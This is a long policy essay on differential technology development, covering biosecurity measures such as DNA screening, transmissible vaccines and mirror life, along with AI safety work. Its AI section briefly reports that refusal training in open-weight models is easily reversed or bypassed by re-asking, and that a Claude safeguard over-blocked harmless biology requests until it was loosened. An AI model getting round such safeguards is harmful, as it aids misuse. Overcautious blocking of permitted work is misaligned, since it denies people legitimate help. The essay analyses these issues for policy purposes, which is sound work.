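Institutions usually assess dual-use research in panels, which Greene and colleagues expect to disagree less than individuals do. But a panel may include no one who holds a view that is fairly common in the profession. Two of the eight experts who answered the question would have stopped the insect project. If a quarter of all experts would, a random panel of five has a 0.75⁵ chance, or about 24%, of including none of them. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is about 51%. Discussion is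 unlikely to supply the missing view, because groups that start out in agreement tend to become more certain.

The study probably overstates how much experts disagree in ordinary reviews. Greene and colleagues chose projects that had raised concern, and the competition's rules exclude the most dangerous work, so no project was obviously safe or obviously dangerous. Reviewers also could not question the project teams. The sample was small, and the study does not show which experts were right.

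Despite these limits, the difficulty for differential technology development remains. A funder needs only to rank projects by danger, but participants' average ratings for three of the four projects were statistically indistinguishable. Students rated each project before and after answering the guided questions, and their average ratings barely changed. Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers state which harm they expect and how it would come about, so that others can see the source of a disagreement. This fits with later versions of the proposal, which ask people to begin with a specific risk.

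The results also give some support to the proposal's emphasis on protection. Across 100 assessments by experts and students, the most popular precaution was studying countermeasures, which 60 endorsed, while only 11 favoured stopping the project. People who disagree about how dangerous a project is may still support research into defences against it.

### Delaying a technology

Bans tend to hold only under fairly narrow conditions, but Sandberg's review also covers several weaker forms of control. These matter as much as bans for a strategy that depends on timing, because a few years of delay may be enough.

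Control over materials has worked better than control over ideas. Governments could not keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but building a bomb also takes rare materials and difficult engineering. Restrictions on those materials and on key components have slowed the spread of the weapons, although Sandberg thinks that political pressure has mattered more than law. A fairly effective organisation enforces the treaty against chemical weapons. Some states have used these weapons anyway, but they could be far more widespread. The treaty against biological weapons has no such enforcement and relies largely on a taboo.

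Cutting off money works when it passes through few institutions. A 2006 American law stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without outlawing online gambling itself, and a large market aimed at Americans never developed. By contrast, when Congress in 1996 barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, private funders kept stem cell research going, and individual states later added money.

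Secrecy can also delay a technology. Since 1952, American law has allowed the government to order inventors to keep a patent secret if it could harm national security. According to Sandberg, these orders have kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced the number of later inventions based on them, even after the government lifted the orders. This is some of his best evidence that a government can slow a technology's development. But secrecy may also keep a discovery from people who would use it to build a defence.

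A ban can even change the order of technologies for the worse. Decades of drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the banned drugs but failed to stop their production or use, and criminals kept inventing new drugs to evade the legal definitions. Sandberg concludes that bans generally affect research and commerce more than they affect technologies, because scientists and companies usually obey the law. A ban on a dangerous technology may therefore stop the people most likely to make it safer while others keep developing it.

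Some apparent successes are weak evidence that bans work. A 1977 treaty prohibits hostile modification of the weather, but cloud seeding had worked poorly in the Vietnam War and militarily useful weather control still does not exist. People also cite China's historical bans on overseas trade and an Ottoman ban on printing, although the content and effects of both are disputed. Sandberg mostly records whether a ban held, and seldom how many years it delayed a technology, which someone trying to shorten a gap would need to know.

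The mathematician John von Neumann suggested such a figure in 1955, when he doubted that anyone could separate useful from harmful technology for long and thought that secrecy worked for "perhaps half a decade". Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, responds that even several years could be quite valuable if AI may soon transform society. In the example above, five years is enough to nearly halve the chance of disaster. There can therefore be a fairly strong case for temporary delay even if von Neumann was right to doubt permanent control.

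### Speeding up protection

The most famous examples of acceleration, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more. Sandberg considers them poor precedents because each was part of a national security race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a better precedent, although its development took decades.

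Funding probably has the largest effect on understudied subjects, where the first studies yield the most knowledge. It also has more effect when researchers can improve a technology that already works. If a remedy needs entirely new tools, they may arrive too late or not at all. Funders therefore have reason to favour neglected, unglamorous work on working technologies.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, measured a change in the direction of innovation after radiation overdoses became public. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation from a CT scanner, which combines many X-ray images into a detailed picture. Other cases emerged, and the New York Times published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years. Galasso and Luo examined whether inventors responded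 by working more on radiation safety.

An earlier version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* compared eight categories of patents for limiting or detecting excess radiation with 132 other categories for the same kinds of device between 2005 and 2015. If the earlier relationship between the two groups had continued, each safety category would have received about 1.6 patents a year after the accidents. The actual number was about 3.4, roughly 110% more. The journal version, published in 2021, reaches the same overall conclusion, that greater fear of radiation encouraged the development of technologies to reduce radiation.

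The 110% figure may be too high, because companies could have moved staff from other radiation work to safety, which would have reduced patenting in the comparison group. Galasso and Luo therefore tried other comparison groups, such as ultrasound and medical implants, and mostly found increases of 56% to 87%. When they excluded every company active in both safety devices and implants, the increase was 36%. Even the highest estimate amounts to only about 14 extra patents a year across the eight categories, and a patent does not guarantee that patients receive less radiation.

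The kind of work the inventors did is as informative as the amount. Some additions were simple, such as alerts that warn the operator of an excessive dose. Others relied on a method of constructing images that manufacturers had known for many years but left unused because it was slower and produced poorer pictures. This method allowed much lower doses than adjusting the standard one did. The science had not forced the industry to wait, which is good evidence that the order in which technologies are developed can depend on what people want at the time.

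Under the 2022 proposal, the alerts and low-dose methods are safety technologies, and ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging, which use no ionizing radiation, are possible substitutes. Galasso and Luo estimate that patents on these substitutes rose by only about 10%. Inventors apparently found it more profitable to make CT safer than to replace it.

*Consumers' risk perception, market demand, and firm innovation* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller effect in China. In 2010 a magazine reported that a popular shampoo contained a substance that causes cancer. Patent applications by makers of household chemicals and pharmaceuticals then rose by about 7.6% relative to those of other manufacturers. This figure covers all patent applications, so it is weaker evidence that companies turned towards safety.

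In both cases, customers wanted safer products and companies supplied them, without a funder or regulator deliberately setting priorities. The American regulator found that the scanner manufacturers had broken no rules, and a bill to require certified operators never became law. A government could try to create similar demand through its own purchases or liability law, but these studies do not test whether that would work as well.

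The demand also came after people had been hurt, as is common. Clancy reports that at least one in 25 scientific papers published in 2020 concerned Covid-19, compared with almost none the year before. American funding for infectious disease research grew quickly in response to AIDS. It grew again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism, a more encouraging precedent for a strategy that depends on protection coming first.

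### Acting late

In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues argued that differential technology development could still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, though they limited this claim to "some harmful technologies" when they announced the preprint.

Speeding up a remedy can still reduce risk after a hazard has appeared, provided the danger continues from year to year. Suppose a hazard with a 2% yearly chance of disaster has existed for twenty years and its remedy is ten years away. Bringing the remedy forward by five years reduces the remaining risk from 18.3% to 9.6%, whatever happened in the previous twenty years. In CT scanning, for example, the dominant imaging method was about thirty years old when the safety patents increased, and Americans had more than 62 million CT scans in 2006. But late action cannot help once a hazard has done irreversible harm, as when someone has already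 released a pathogen or published the instructions for making it.

Waiting can also make the change more expensive. In an article on growth models, Clancy describes how the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues modelled the choice between fossil fuels and renewable energy in 2012. In their model, inventors prefer to improve whichever technology has more customers, so fossil fuels, which start ahead, attract most of the research and pull further ahead. A carbon tax and research subsidies can reverse this process until renewable energy needs no more help, but the gap grows every year that the government delays. If the risky technology has no good substitute, temporary policies are not enough in the model, and safety requires permanently slower growth.

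### Whether slowing science would make people safer

Although the strategy calls for delaying some technologies, a simple model in an appendix to Clancy's work suggests that slowing science in general would reduce safety.

The model rests on the observation that new technology is expensive and usually takes many skilled people to use. Most people do not want to cause mass harm, so those who do tend to work in small groups that cannot recruit openly. Large organisations such as governments can therefore use new discoveries for defence before small groups can use them for attack. In the model, the stock of capabilities grows by a fraction *g* each year. A share *s* of new capabilities is defensive and a share *o* is offensive. Large organisations obtain them at once, and small ones after *T* years. The ratio of defensive capabilities held by large organisations to offensive ones held by small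 groups is then

(*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)ᵀ.

Faster science raises this ratio because more discoveries accumulate during the years that small groups have to wait. This is true even if most discoveries are offensive, though the ratio may still be low in that case.

Clancy next supposes that AI gives small groups a fraction *x* of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. The ratio becomes

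*s* / (*o* × [(1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)ᵀ + *x*]).

The appendix has "+ 1" where the final "+ *x*" should be. This must be an error, because that version does not reduce to the original formula when *x* is zero. With the correction, faster science still raises the ratio whenever *x* is below 1, but the size of the effect changes. The table assumes that defensive and offensive discoveries are equally common and that small groups wait 20 years.

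| Yearly growth in capabilities | Without AI | AI spreads half (*x* = 0.5) | AI spreads nine-tenths (*x* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.49 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| 3% | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| 4% | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.06 |

Without AI, doubling the growth rate from 2% to 4% improves the ratio by 47%. The improvement falls to 15% if AI spreads half of the restricted capabilities, and to about 2% if it spreads nine-tenths. Growth would have to rise from 2% to about 5.5% to undo the effect of spreading half of the capabilities. The model therefore gives a weak reason to speed up science in the situation that worries Clancy most.

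The model gives a reason to reject slowing everything at once, but not selective delay. Keeping new capabilities from small groups for 30 years instead of 20 raises the ratio at 2% growth from 1.49 to 1.81, the same improvement as raising growth to 3%. Limiting what AI spreads from a half to a quarter raises the ratio from 1.20 to 1.32, slightly better than raising growth to 3%. Moving research from offensive to defensive work also raises the ratio. All of these are forms of differential technology development.

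The ratio is an imperfect measure of safety. Faster science also increases the number of offensive capabilities that small groups hold. After 40 years of 2% growth, they have about 1.5 times as many as large organisations had at the start, and after 40 years of 4% growth, 2.2 times as many. A single weapon without a matching defence could be enough for a disaster, however many defences exist against other weapons. The model also assumes that large organisations never attack anyone, so it leaves out races between rival states, which can make a safer technology more dangerous.

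Clancy himself finds that the gain in safety is probably small. He assumes that an extra year's worth of scientific progress, achieved through better institutions, would reduce the yearly danger from engineered pandemics by about 0.26%, in line with past progress against ordinary causes of death. Because the extra progress would also make the danger arrive sooner, it would have to reduce the yearly danger by about 2% to lower the overall risk of extinction.

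A lasting increase in the speed of all research could help in another way, by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose a hazard is due in 10 years and its remedy in 20. If all research runs 25% faster from now on, they arrive in years 8 and 16, and the chance of disaster between them falls from 18.3% to 14.9%. If all research runs 20% slower, they arrive in years 12.5 and 25, and the chance rises to 22.3%. Delaying the hazard alone by five years cuts the chance to 9.6%, but it requires someone to know which technology is the hazard.

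Clancy discusses a similar argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who uses a model in which people spend more on safety as they become richer. If current technology is already dangerous enough to destroy civilisation, faster growth may bring that spending sooner and reduce the number of years at risk. The argument holds only if safety spending catches up with the dangers that growth creates, and in some versions of the model it never does.

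The harm done by delay depends heavily on how much research it stops. Clancy's main calculation considers the least selective form, a one-year pause in science. Counting only deaths, he finds that science does more good than harm unless new biological dangers would raise yearly mortality by more than about 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points. He derives much lower estimates of this increase from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, about half specialists and half "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

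Including extinction makes it much less certain whether a pause would be worthwhile. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from engineered pandemics of about 0.023% once the danger begins, more than 140 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%. A pause would be worthwhile if humanity's long-term future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of present world welfare on the specialists' figure, or roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years on the superforecasters'. Clancy favours the superforecasters, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower estimates of the risk. Delaying only a few hazardous lines of research would sacrifice far less than a general pause, so it could be worthwhile even on fairly low estimates of the risk, provided reviewers choose those lines correctly.

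## The categories applied to biological risk

Before co-writing the 2022 proposal, Sandbrink had already singled out vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals as research he thought funders should avoid. These vaccines are hard to place in the proposal's categories because he considered them dangerous, but they are meant to prevent pandemics.

### Vaccines that spread by themselves

Most new infectious diseases reach people from animals, but vaccinating wild animals usually means catching them one at a time. A self-spreading vaccine avoids this. Researchers take a mild virus that already circulates in a species and add a small piece of the pathogen they want to protect against. The altered virus then passes from animal to animal and immunizes each one.

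Researchers have tested a contagious vaccine in the field only once, as Craig (2022) recounts in *The controversial quest to make a 'contagious' vaccine*. In 1999 a Spanish team caught 147 rabbits on a small island, vaccinated about half against two rabbit diseases and released them all. About a month later, 56% of the recaptured unvaccinated rabbits had antibodies to both diseases. If those rabbits were typical and every direct vaccination worked, the vaccine reached about 78% of the 147 rabbits. More recent projects have targeted Ebola, bovine tuberculosis and Lassa fever, which rats spread to more than 300,000 people a year in West Africa. One simulation suggests that a Lassa vaccine that worked as intended could cut transmission among the rodents by 95% in less than a year.

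Sandbrink, Watson, Hebbeler and Esvelt raised two concerns in their letter *Safety and security concerns regarding transmissible vaccines* (2021), according to a summary in The Varsity's *Self-disseminating vaccines might end next pandemic* (2022). They worried that such a vaccine might itself become a disease, because nobody can predict how it will evolve in the wild. They also worried that the research could help someone build a biological weapon, because it teaches people how to control the way a virus spreads.

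The history of the myxoma virus gives some support to the worry about accidents. In 1952 a man in France released the virus to keep rabbits out of his garden, and it devastated Europe's rabbits. In 2018 Spanish researchers noticed hares dying from a myxoma virus that had mixed with another virus and jumped species. Juan Bárcena, who worked on the island vaccine as a student, no longer advocates the technology. Its developers reply that the viruses they now use each infect a single species, and that nobody has documented one crossing to another. Scott Nuismer, who models these vaccines, worries more about the ecological effects. If Lassa fever keeps rat numbers down, vaccinating the rats could make their population surge.

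The two worries call for different protection, as the following table shows.

| Category | Example | Effect on accidents | Effect on deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | A genetic limit on how often the vaccine can multiply | Reduces the risk | May increase it |
| Defensive technology | Disease surveillance and treatments for people | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm |
| Substitute technology | Vaccines in bait, or ordinary vaccines for people and livestock | Removes the risk where it replaces the original | Removes the need for the research |

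A safety technology that guards against accidents can also be a risk-increasing technology with respect to misuse. Sandbrink told Craig that even preventing some of the vaccines' harmful consequences involves adjusting how well a virus spreads and how stable its genes are, and that these skills also apply to making pandemic viruses.

In 2024, Streicker, Griffiths and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Developing transmissible vaccines for animal infectious diseases*. The group, which included Esvelt, contained both supporters and critics of the technology. They would start only with a virus that is harmless enough and specific to one species, and return it to that species. They would rule out changes that make the virus spread better, cause more disease or infect more species, along with any technique that would be dangerous in a human virus. Such a vaccine will probably lose its added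 gene over time and stop working. The group accepts this as a natural limit, although it may mean releasing the vaccine repeatedly. They would move testing from the laboratory to enclosures or islands, and set the conditions for continuing in advance. They knew of no release of any of the new vaccines into a natural population.

These rules make the vaccine safer mostly through the choice of virus, so they require little new engineering that someone could misuse. Alec Redwood, who works on the Lassa vaccine, argues for continuing for a different reason: he thinks it is better to have a finished vaccine in reserve, even if nobody ever uses it. His argument addresses the fear of accidents but not the fear of misuse, since the knowledge exists whether or not the vaccine is used.

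*Differential technology development* suggests two substitutes, which are delivering the vaccine without a virus and altering the virus in ways that it does not pass on to its offspring. Neither seems to offer similar benefits here, because a vaccine without a virus cannot spread by itself, and a virus that does not pass on the added gene gives the next animal no protection. The second option also changes the risky technology, so by the paper's definitions it would be a safety technology rather than a substitute.

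Other substitutes offer part of the benefit. Vaccines in bait already protect some wildlife, but many species will not take bait. Sandbrink and his co-authors preferred "transferable" vaccines, which spread from a treated animal to those that touch it, but no further. These need more labour and reach fewer remote animals. Craig reports that Sandbrink also recommends teaching people to handle wildlife safely, better surveillance, and more work on conventional vaccines and drugs. Such measures could protect people about as well in some places, but they do nothing for the great apes that die of Ebola, so how good a substitute is depends on whether the aim is to protect human health or wildlife.

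### Gene therapy and methods that carry over

Research can raise worries about misuse even if no one is planning to release a virus. Doctors treat some genetic disorders with a viral vector, a modified virus that carries a working gene into the patient's cells. Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Insidious Insights* that research on better vectors could also help someone make a pandemic virus.

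They do not object to the vectors themselves. One of the main vectors comes from adeno-associated virus, or AAV, which cannot multiply without help from another virus. An improved AAV is therefore not a pandemic threat, and knowledge that applies only to AAV is hard to misuse. But researchers also want methods that work on many viruses, for instance to stop patients' immune systems from destroying the vector. Such a method could also work on a virus that spreads between people. Computer models add to the concern because they could replace much of the skill this work now requires, and nobody can take back code once it is public.

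These methods are risky because they are general, which also makes them useful, since a general method helps more patients. Oversight is poorly suited to identifying this risk. Sandbrink and colleagues point out that American policies at the time did not cover insights that carry over from one virus to another, and that the agencies applying those policies often also funded the research.

They rank the alternatives by how easily someone could misuse them. The safest is delivery without a virus, for example in lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fatty particles that also carry mRNA vaccines. Next come treatments that temporarily calm the patient's immune system, and coatings that a virus does not pass on to its offspring. Inherited changes to viruses such as AAV carry more risk, and inherited changes to viruses that can spread between people carry the most. In the proposal's terms, nanoparticles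 are a substitute technology and coatings are a safety technology. Here, unlike in wildlife, a change that the virus does not pass on can be enough, because the vector only has to treat one patient.

Sandbrink and colleagues recommend that developers build and apply computer models only for AAV and other viruses that cannot spread between people unaided, until there is a way to restrict the code and data to legitimate researchers. This recommendation, published seven months before the preprint, is a clear example of differential technology development. It delays the dangerous application until a specific safeguard exists and lets most of the medical work continue.

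The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about what could carry over. *Insidious Insights* does not test how well any method carries over, and it accepts that the models of the time may have been hard to apply to other viruses. Since experienced reviewers disagree widely about dual-use risk, many would probably set the limit elsewhere. The limit is also imperfect, because others can still learn from a model used only on AAV how to build one for something more dangerous. Developers have been slow to add safeguards of any kind. Only 3% of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

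The substitute has better prospects. Nanoparticles are easier to manufacture than viral vectors, can carry larger genes, and do not provoke the antibodies that can make a second dose of a viral vector useless. Companies therefore have reasons unrelated to biosecurity for choosing them. Their main drawback is that they are hard to direct to particular tissues. Funding research on that problem would help remove the main reason to keep using viruses.

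### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone with the knowledge to design a dangerous virus would still have to build it. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a June 2026 report from the American think tank IFP, concludes that almost every route to engineering such a virus relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and that a few suppliers in a few countries make most of the complex kind. Checking what customers order is therefore one of the main proposed defences against misuse.

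Hoffmann, Diggans and colleagues (2023) describe how DNA suppliers screen orders in *Safety by design*. Software compares each order with the genes of regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist looks into what the DNA does, who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense. Many alarms are false, and each must be reviewed by someone who typically has a doctorate. As DNA gets cheaper, screening therefore makes up a growing share of the price. If a check costs $5 on average, it adds 5% to a $100 order but 25% to a $20 order, so a supplier that skips the check can undercut one that does not.

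Screening is a safety technology relative to DNA synthesis, because the supplier builds it into the service and it protects nobody unless the supplier adopts it. It is also a defensive technology relative to the methods discussed in *Insidious Insights*, because it leaves those methods unchanged and works without the consent of the person who wants to misuse them. The first description matters more for policy, because suppliers pay for screening while everyone else gets most of the benefit, as with carbon capture. There is therefore a good case for making screening compulsory.

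The United States issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and many suppliers of longer sequences chose to screen. When Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2023, no country yet required screening. A 2024 US framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, explained in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Violators can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in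 October 2027.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. New machines must not run any job that approved software has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This is plainly a safety technology, but it arrives late because laboratories already own many older machines. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall raises this problem in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report. The report notes that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

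The larger gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, who may include the people most likely to misuse DNA. In terms of the earlier example, the government has imposed the safeguard mainly on the careful users. The policy can still protect against the others if suppliers find it simplest to screen everybody, as Esvelt hopes they will. NTI observes that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress could close the gap.

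Screening can be useful without being universal. IFP estimates that about 80% of suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully, provided that outsiders cannot tell which ones do. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set similar goals for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen, and 90% should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and each of those caught 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order placed with a random supplier would be caught 72% of the time. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could always avoid being caught, so the protection depends heavily on keeping that information secret.

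Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares American screening efforts with initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even without a treaty. That would be a considerable advantage over most attempts to delay a technology, which need rivals to agree.

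### Genetic containment

Screening controls who gets DNA, while genetic containment alters an organism so that it or its genes cannot spread outside the conditions its makers intended. For example, engineers can make a microbe depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory.

Containment is a safety technology, and it works best when engineers plan for it early. In *Context matters*, Kallergi, Asin‐Garcia and colleagues (2020) recommend considering an organism's eventual use from the start, since a safeguard that suits a sealed factory tank may not suit a field. Safe Genes, an American military research programme mentioned in Sandberg's chapter, shows how containment and defence can complement each other. Some of its work aimed to modify gene editing itself to make it controllable and reversible. Other work looked for ways to clean up engineered genes after a spill, a defence that can help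 even when the organism's makers took no precautions.

Containment protects against accidents far better than against malice, because someone who wants to cause an epidemic will not use it. Screening orders protects better against such a person.

A more ambitious form of containment, called xenobiology, gives an organism a genetic code that natural life cannot read, so that it cannot exchange genes with natural organisms. Sandberg warns that this approach also has risks, and that researchers need to make sure such organisms do not gain an advantage over natural ones. They could gain one if their unfamiliar biology also prevented natural enemies from attacking them.

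### Mirror bacteria

That danger is most serious for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Many biological molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and life uses mainly one of each pair. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror microbe.

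In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could evade immune defences and disrupt ecosystems. Gwynne (2025), in *Balancing Research's Risks and Rewards*, describes their article as a call for a temporary halt and a wider public discussion, and compares it with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Scientists at Asilomar agreed to resume most experiments under physical and genetic containment, but no existing safeguard is clearly adequate for mirror bacteria.

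Mirror life is an unusually favourable case for delay. It meets one of Sandberg's conditions for foreseeing harm, because the danger comes from the technology's defining feature. No mirror organism exists, so no company or patient depends on one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the possible creation of one 10 to 30 years away. Delay would also sacrifice relatively little, because much of the medical promise lies in individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

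Scientists have responded more clearly than governments have. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that researchers internationally have taken up the issue, and *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes some of them pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that nearly everyone agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. The 2024 article also asked funders to make clear that they would not support attempts to create it. Glickstein, writing in November 2026, describes policy discussions as still emerging and explains the subject to officials who may be new to it.

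Agreement about mirror life has not settled what to do about the research that leads towards it. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, partly because scientists have to decide which research to restrict. A mirror molecule may make a good drug, and tools for producing such molecules cheaply would be valuable, but some of those tools could also bring a mirror cell closer. Strict limits give up real benefits, while loose ones leave less work for anybody who decides to build a mirror cell.

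Delay shortens the unprotected period only if a good defence is on its way, so its purpose here is also unclear. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way of detecting mirror life, which could help to enforce a ban and give early warning. But detection would not protect a forest, and vaccinating people would not protect crops or wild animals. If no adequate defence is possible, the delay has no natural end and amounts to a ban. Later versions of the proposal allow for this, but the argument then has little to do with the order in which technologies arrive.

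### What biology made possible

Judged by adoption, safety technology and delay have achieved the most in these cases, though nobody can say how many attacks or accidents either has prevented. Screening was once voluntary and has become a condition of American research funding, and the researchers best placed to create mirror bacteria largely agree that they should not. Both depend on having few people to persuade. A small number of suppliers make most complex DNA, and few laboratories could work towards a mirror cell.

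Substitutes have done well where they had advantages besides safety. Nanoparticles may displace many viral vectors because they are easier to make and to use repeatedly. No comparable substitute exists for immunizing wild animals that will not take bait, so Streicker and colleagues had to look for a safer version of the original technology.

Defensive technologies matter most when the other measures fail. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, since people can modify organisms without ordering new DNA. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Sandberg recommends universal vaccines against whole families of viruses as a response to experiments that make individual viruses more dangerous. Since most of these measures also help in a natural pandemic, a government can pay for them without first estimating how likely an attack is.

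The conditions that favour screening may not last. As benchtop machines improve, more laboratories will be able to make their own DNA, and safeguards will have to work on every machine sold, not just at a few suppliers.

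## Sorting AI work into the three categories

In the abstracts of all three versions, Sandbrink and colleagues recommend their approach for synthetic biology and AI, but they don't place any AI research in a category there. Sandberg comes closer to doing so in his chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, where he describes the approach as "very clear" in the case of AI alignment research. By alignment he means designing a system motivated to behave well, or at least not to pursue goals opposed to human flourishing. He thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe, so the method should come first.

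Sandberg doesn't say which category alignment belongs to, but by the definitions it is a safety technology because it changes the AI system itself. As an alternative, he considers restricting what a system can do, as when a factory keeps its robots away from people. He objects that such limits suit only some applications and rule out many of the most valuable ones, such as self-driving cars and systems that answer open-ended questions. He therefore thinks controlling a smart system's motivations is far more feasible than confining an unruly one.

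Like other safety technologies, alignment helps only if developers adopt it. If one company aligns its system and a competitor does not, the competitor's system is as dangerous as before.

### Misuse and harm by the AI itself

Alignment seems like a clear case partly because Sandberg is thinking of one risk, that an AI system will cause harm nobody intended. People can also misuse AI, for example to break into computers or develop a pathogen. Suppose a developer perfects a method of making a model do exactly what its user intends. The model becomes much less likely to cause harm on its own, but more useful to a criminal, because it will do what the criminal intends too.

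The table below applies the definitions to each risk separately. The placements follow from the definitions and are not Sandberg's or his co-authors' own.

| AI work | Risk that people misuse AI | Risk that AI itself acts harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow its user's intentions | May increase the risk | Safety technology |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Safety technology | Little direct effect |
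| Removing dangerous knowledge from training data | Safety technology | Safety technology, but only against harm that requires the missing knowledge |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Defensive technology | Defensive technology |
| Building AI that makes predictions but does not act | Little protection, since people can act on the predictions | Substitute technology |

Fixing software flaws protects well against both human and AI intruders, because neither can exploit a fixed flaw. A government can pay for this work without first deciding which of the two is the more serious risk.

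The sorting changes again if the risk comes from a technology other than AI. Sandberg describes an argument that a safe superintelligent AI could detect and solve the problems that nanotechnology and biotechnology create. Relative to those risks, AI would be a defensive technology, and delaying it would leave people exposed for longer. The argument favours a "cautious but speedy approach to AI", but Sandberg notes that researchers still debate whether it is correct. He adds that even a superintelligence might be unable to handle some risks, and that its existence could create new ones. Only particular kinds of AI work, rather than AI as a whole, can therefore be sorted usefully.

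### Changing what a model knows

Developers commonly guard against misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. This works poorly for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The British government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the parameters can often reverse such training easily. The institute's testers did not need to reverse it when the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, because they could just ask again a few times.

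O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a more durable safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model never learned the material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then simulated an attack by training the finished models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times the resistance achieved by earlier methods that developers apply after the main training. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

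In the earlier example, a safety technology prevented none of the harm from users who remove safeguards. Filtering the training data could prevent some of it, because these users would have to put the missing knowledge back. Filtering also illustrates Sandberg's maxim about building security in, since a developer has to do it before training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so filtering hinders a novice more than someone who already has the right documents. The models were also small, and a more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering would probably be much harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it.

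### Whether safety work makes AI more capable

AI safety research can also bring powerful AI closer. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they had trained on people's judgements of its answers. The training made the model somewhat more truthful and less offensive, but also far more useful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

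Research that speeds up both a hazard and its safeguard shortens the time we are unprotected only if it speeds up the safeguard more. An alignment method that brings reliable control forward by three years and powerful AI forward by one year would still shorten that time.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for a related problem. They gave each model a single capability score based on its results on ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks tracked that score across models. Many tracked it closely, including those on a popular test of truthfulness. A developer could therefore appear to make progress on safety just by training a larger model. Under differential technology development, funding work on a property that improves anyway as models become more capable is a poor use of money, even if the property is valuable. However, the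 correlations do not show that research on those properties speeds up AI, and the models studied are now old.

Some recent safeguards clearly make models less useful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a system, introduced in June 2026, that used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer Fable 5 users' questions on certain topics. Anthropic set the system cautiously and acknowledged that it would sometimes catch harmless requests, although it triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

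Such safeguards can still affect the pace of AI by making a company willing to release a stronger model. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly". This may be a case of risk compensation. The effect matters less if competitors would soon have released a similar model without safeguards.

### One model in two forms

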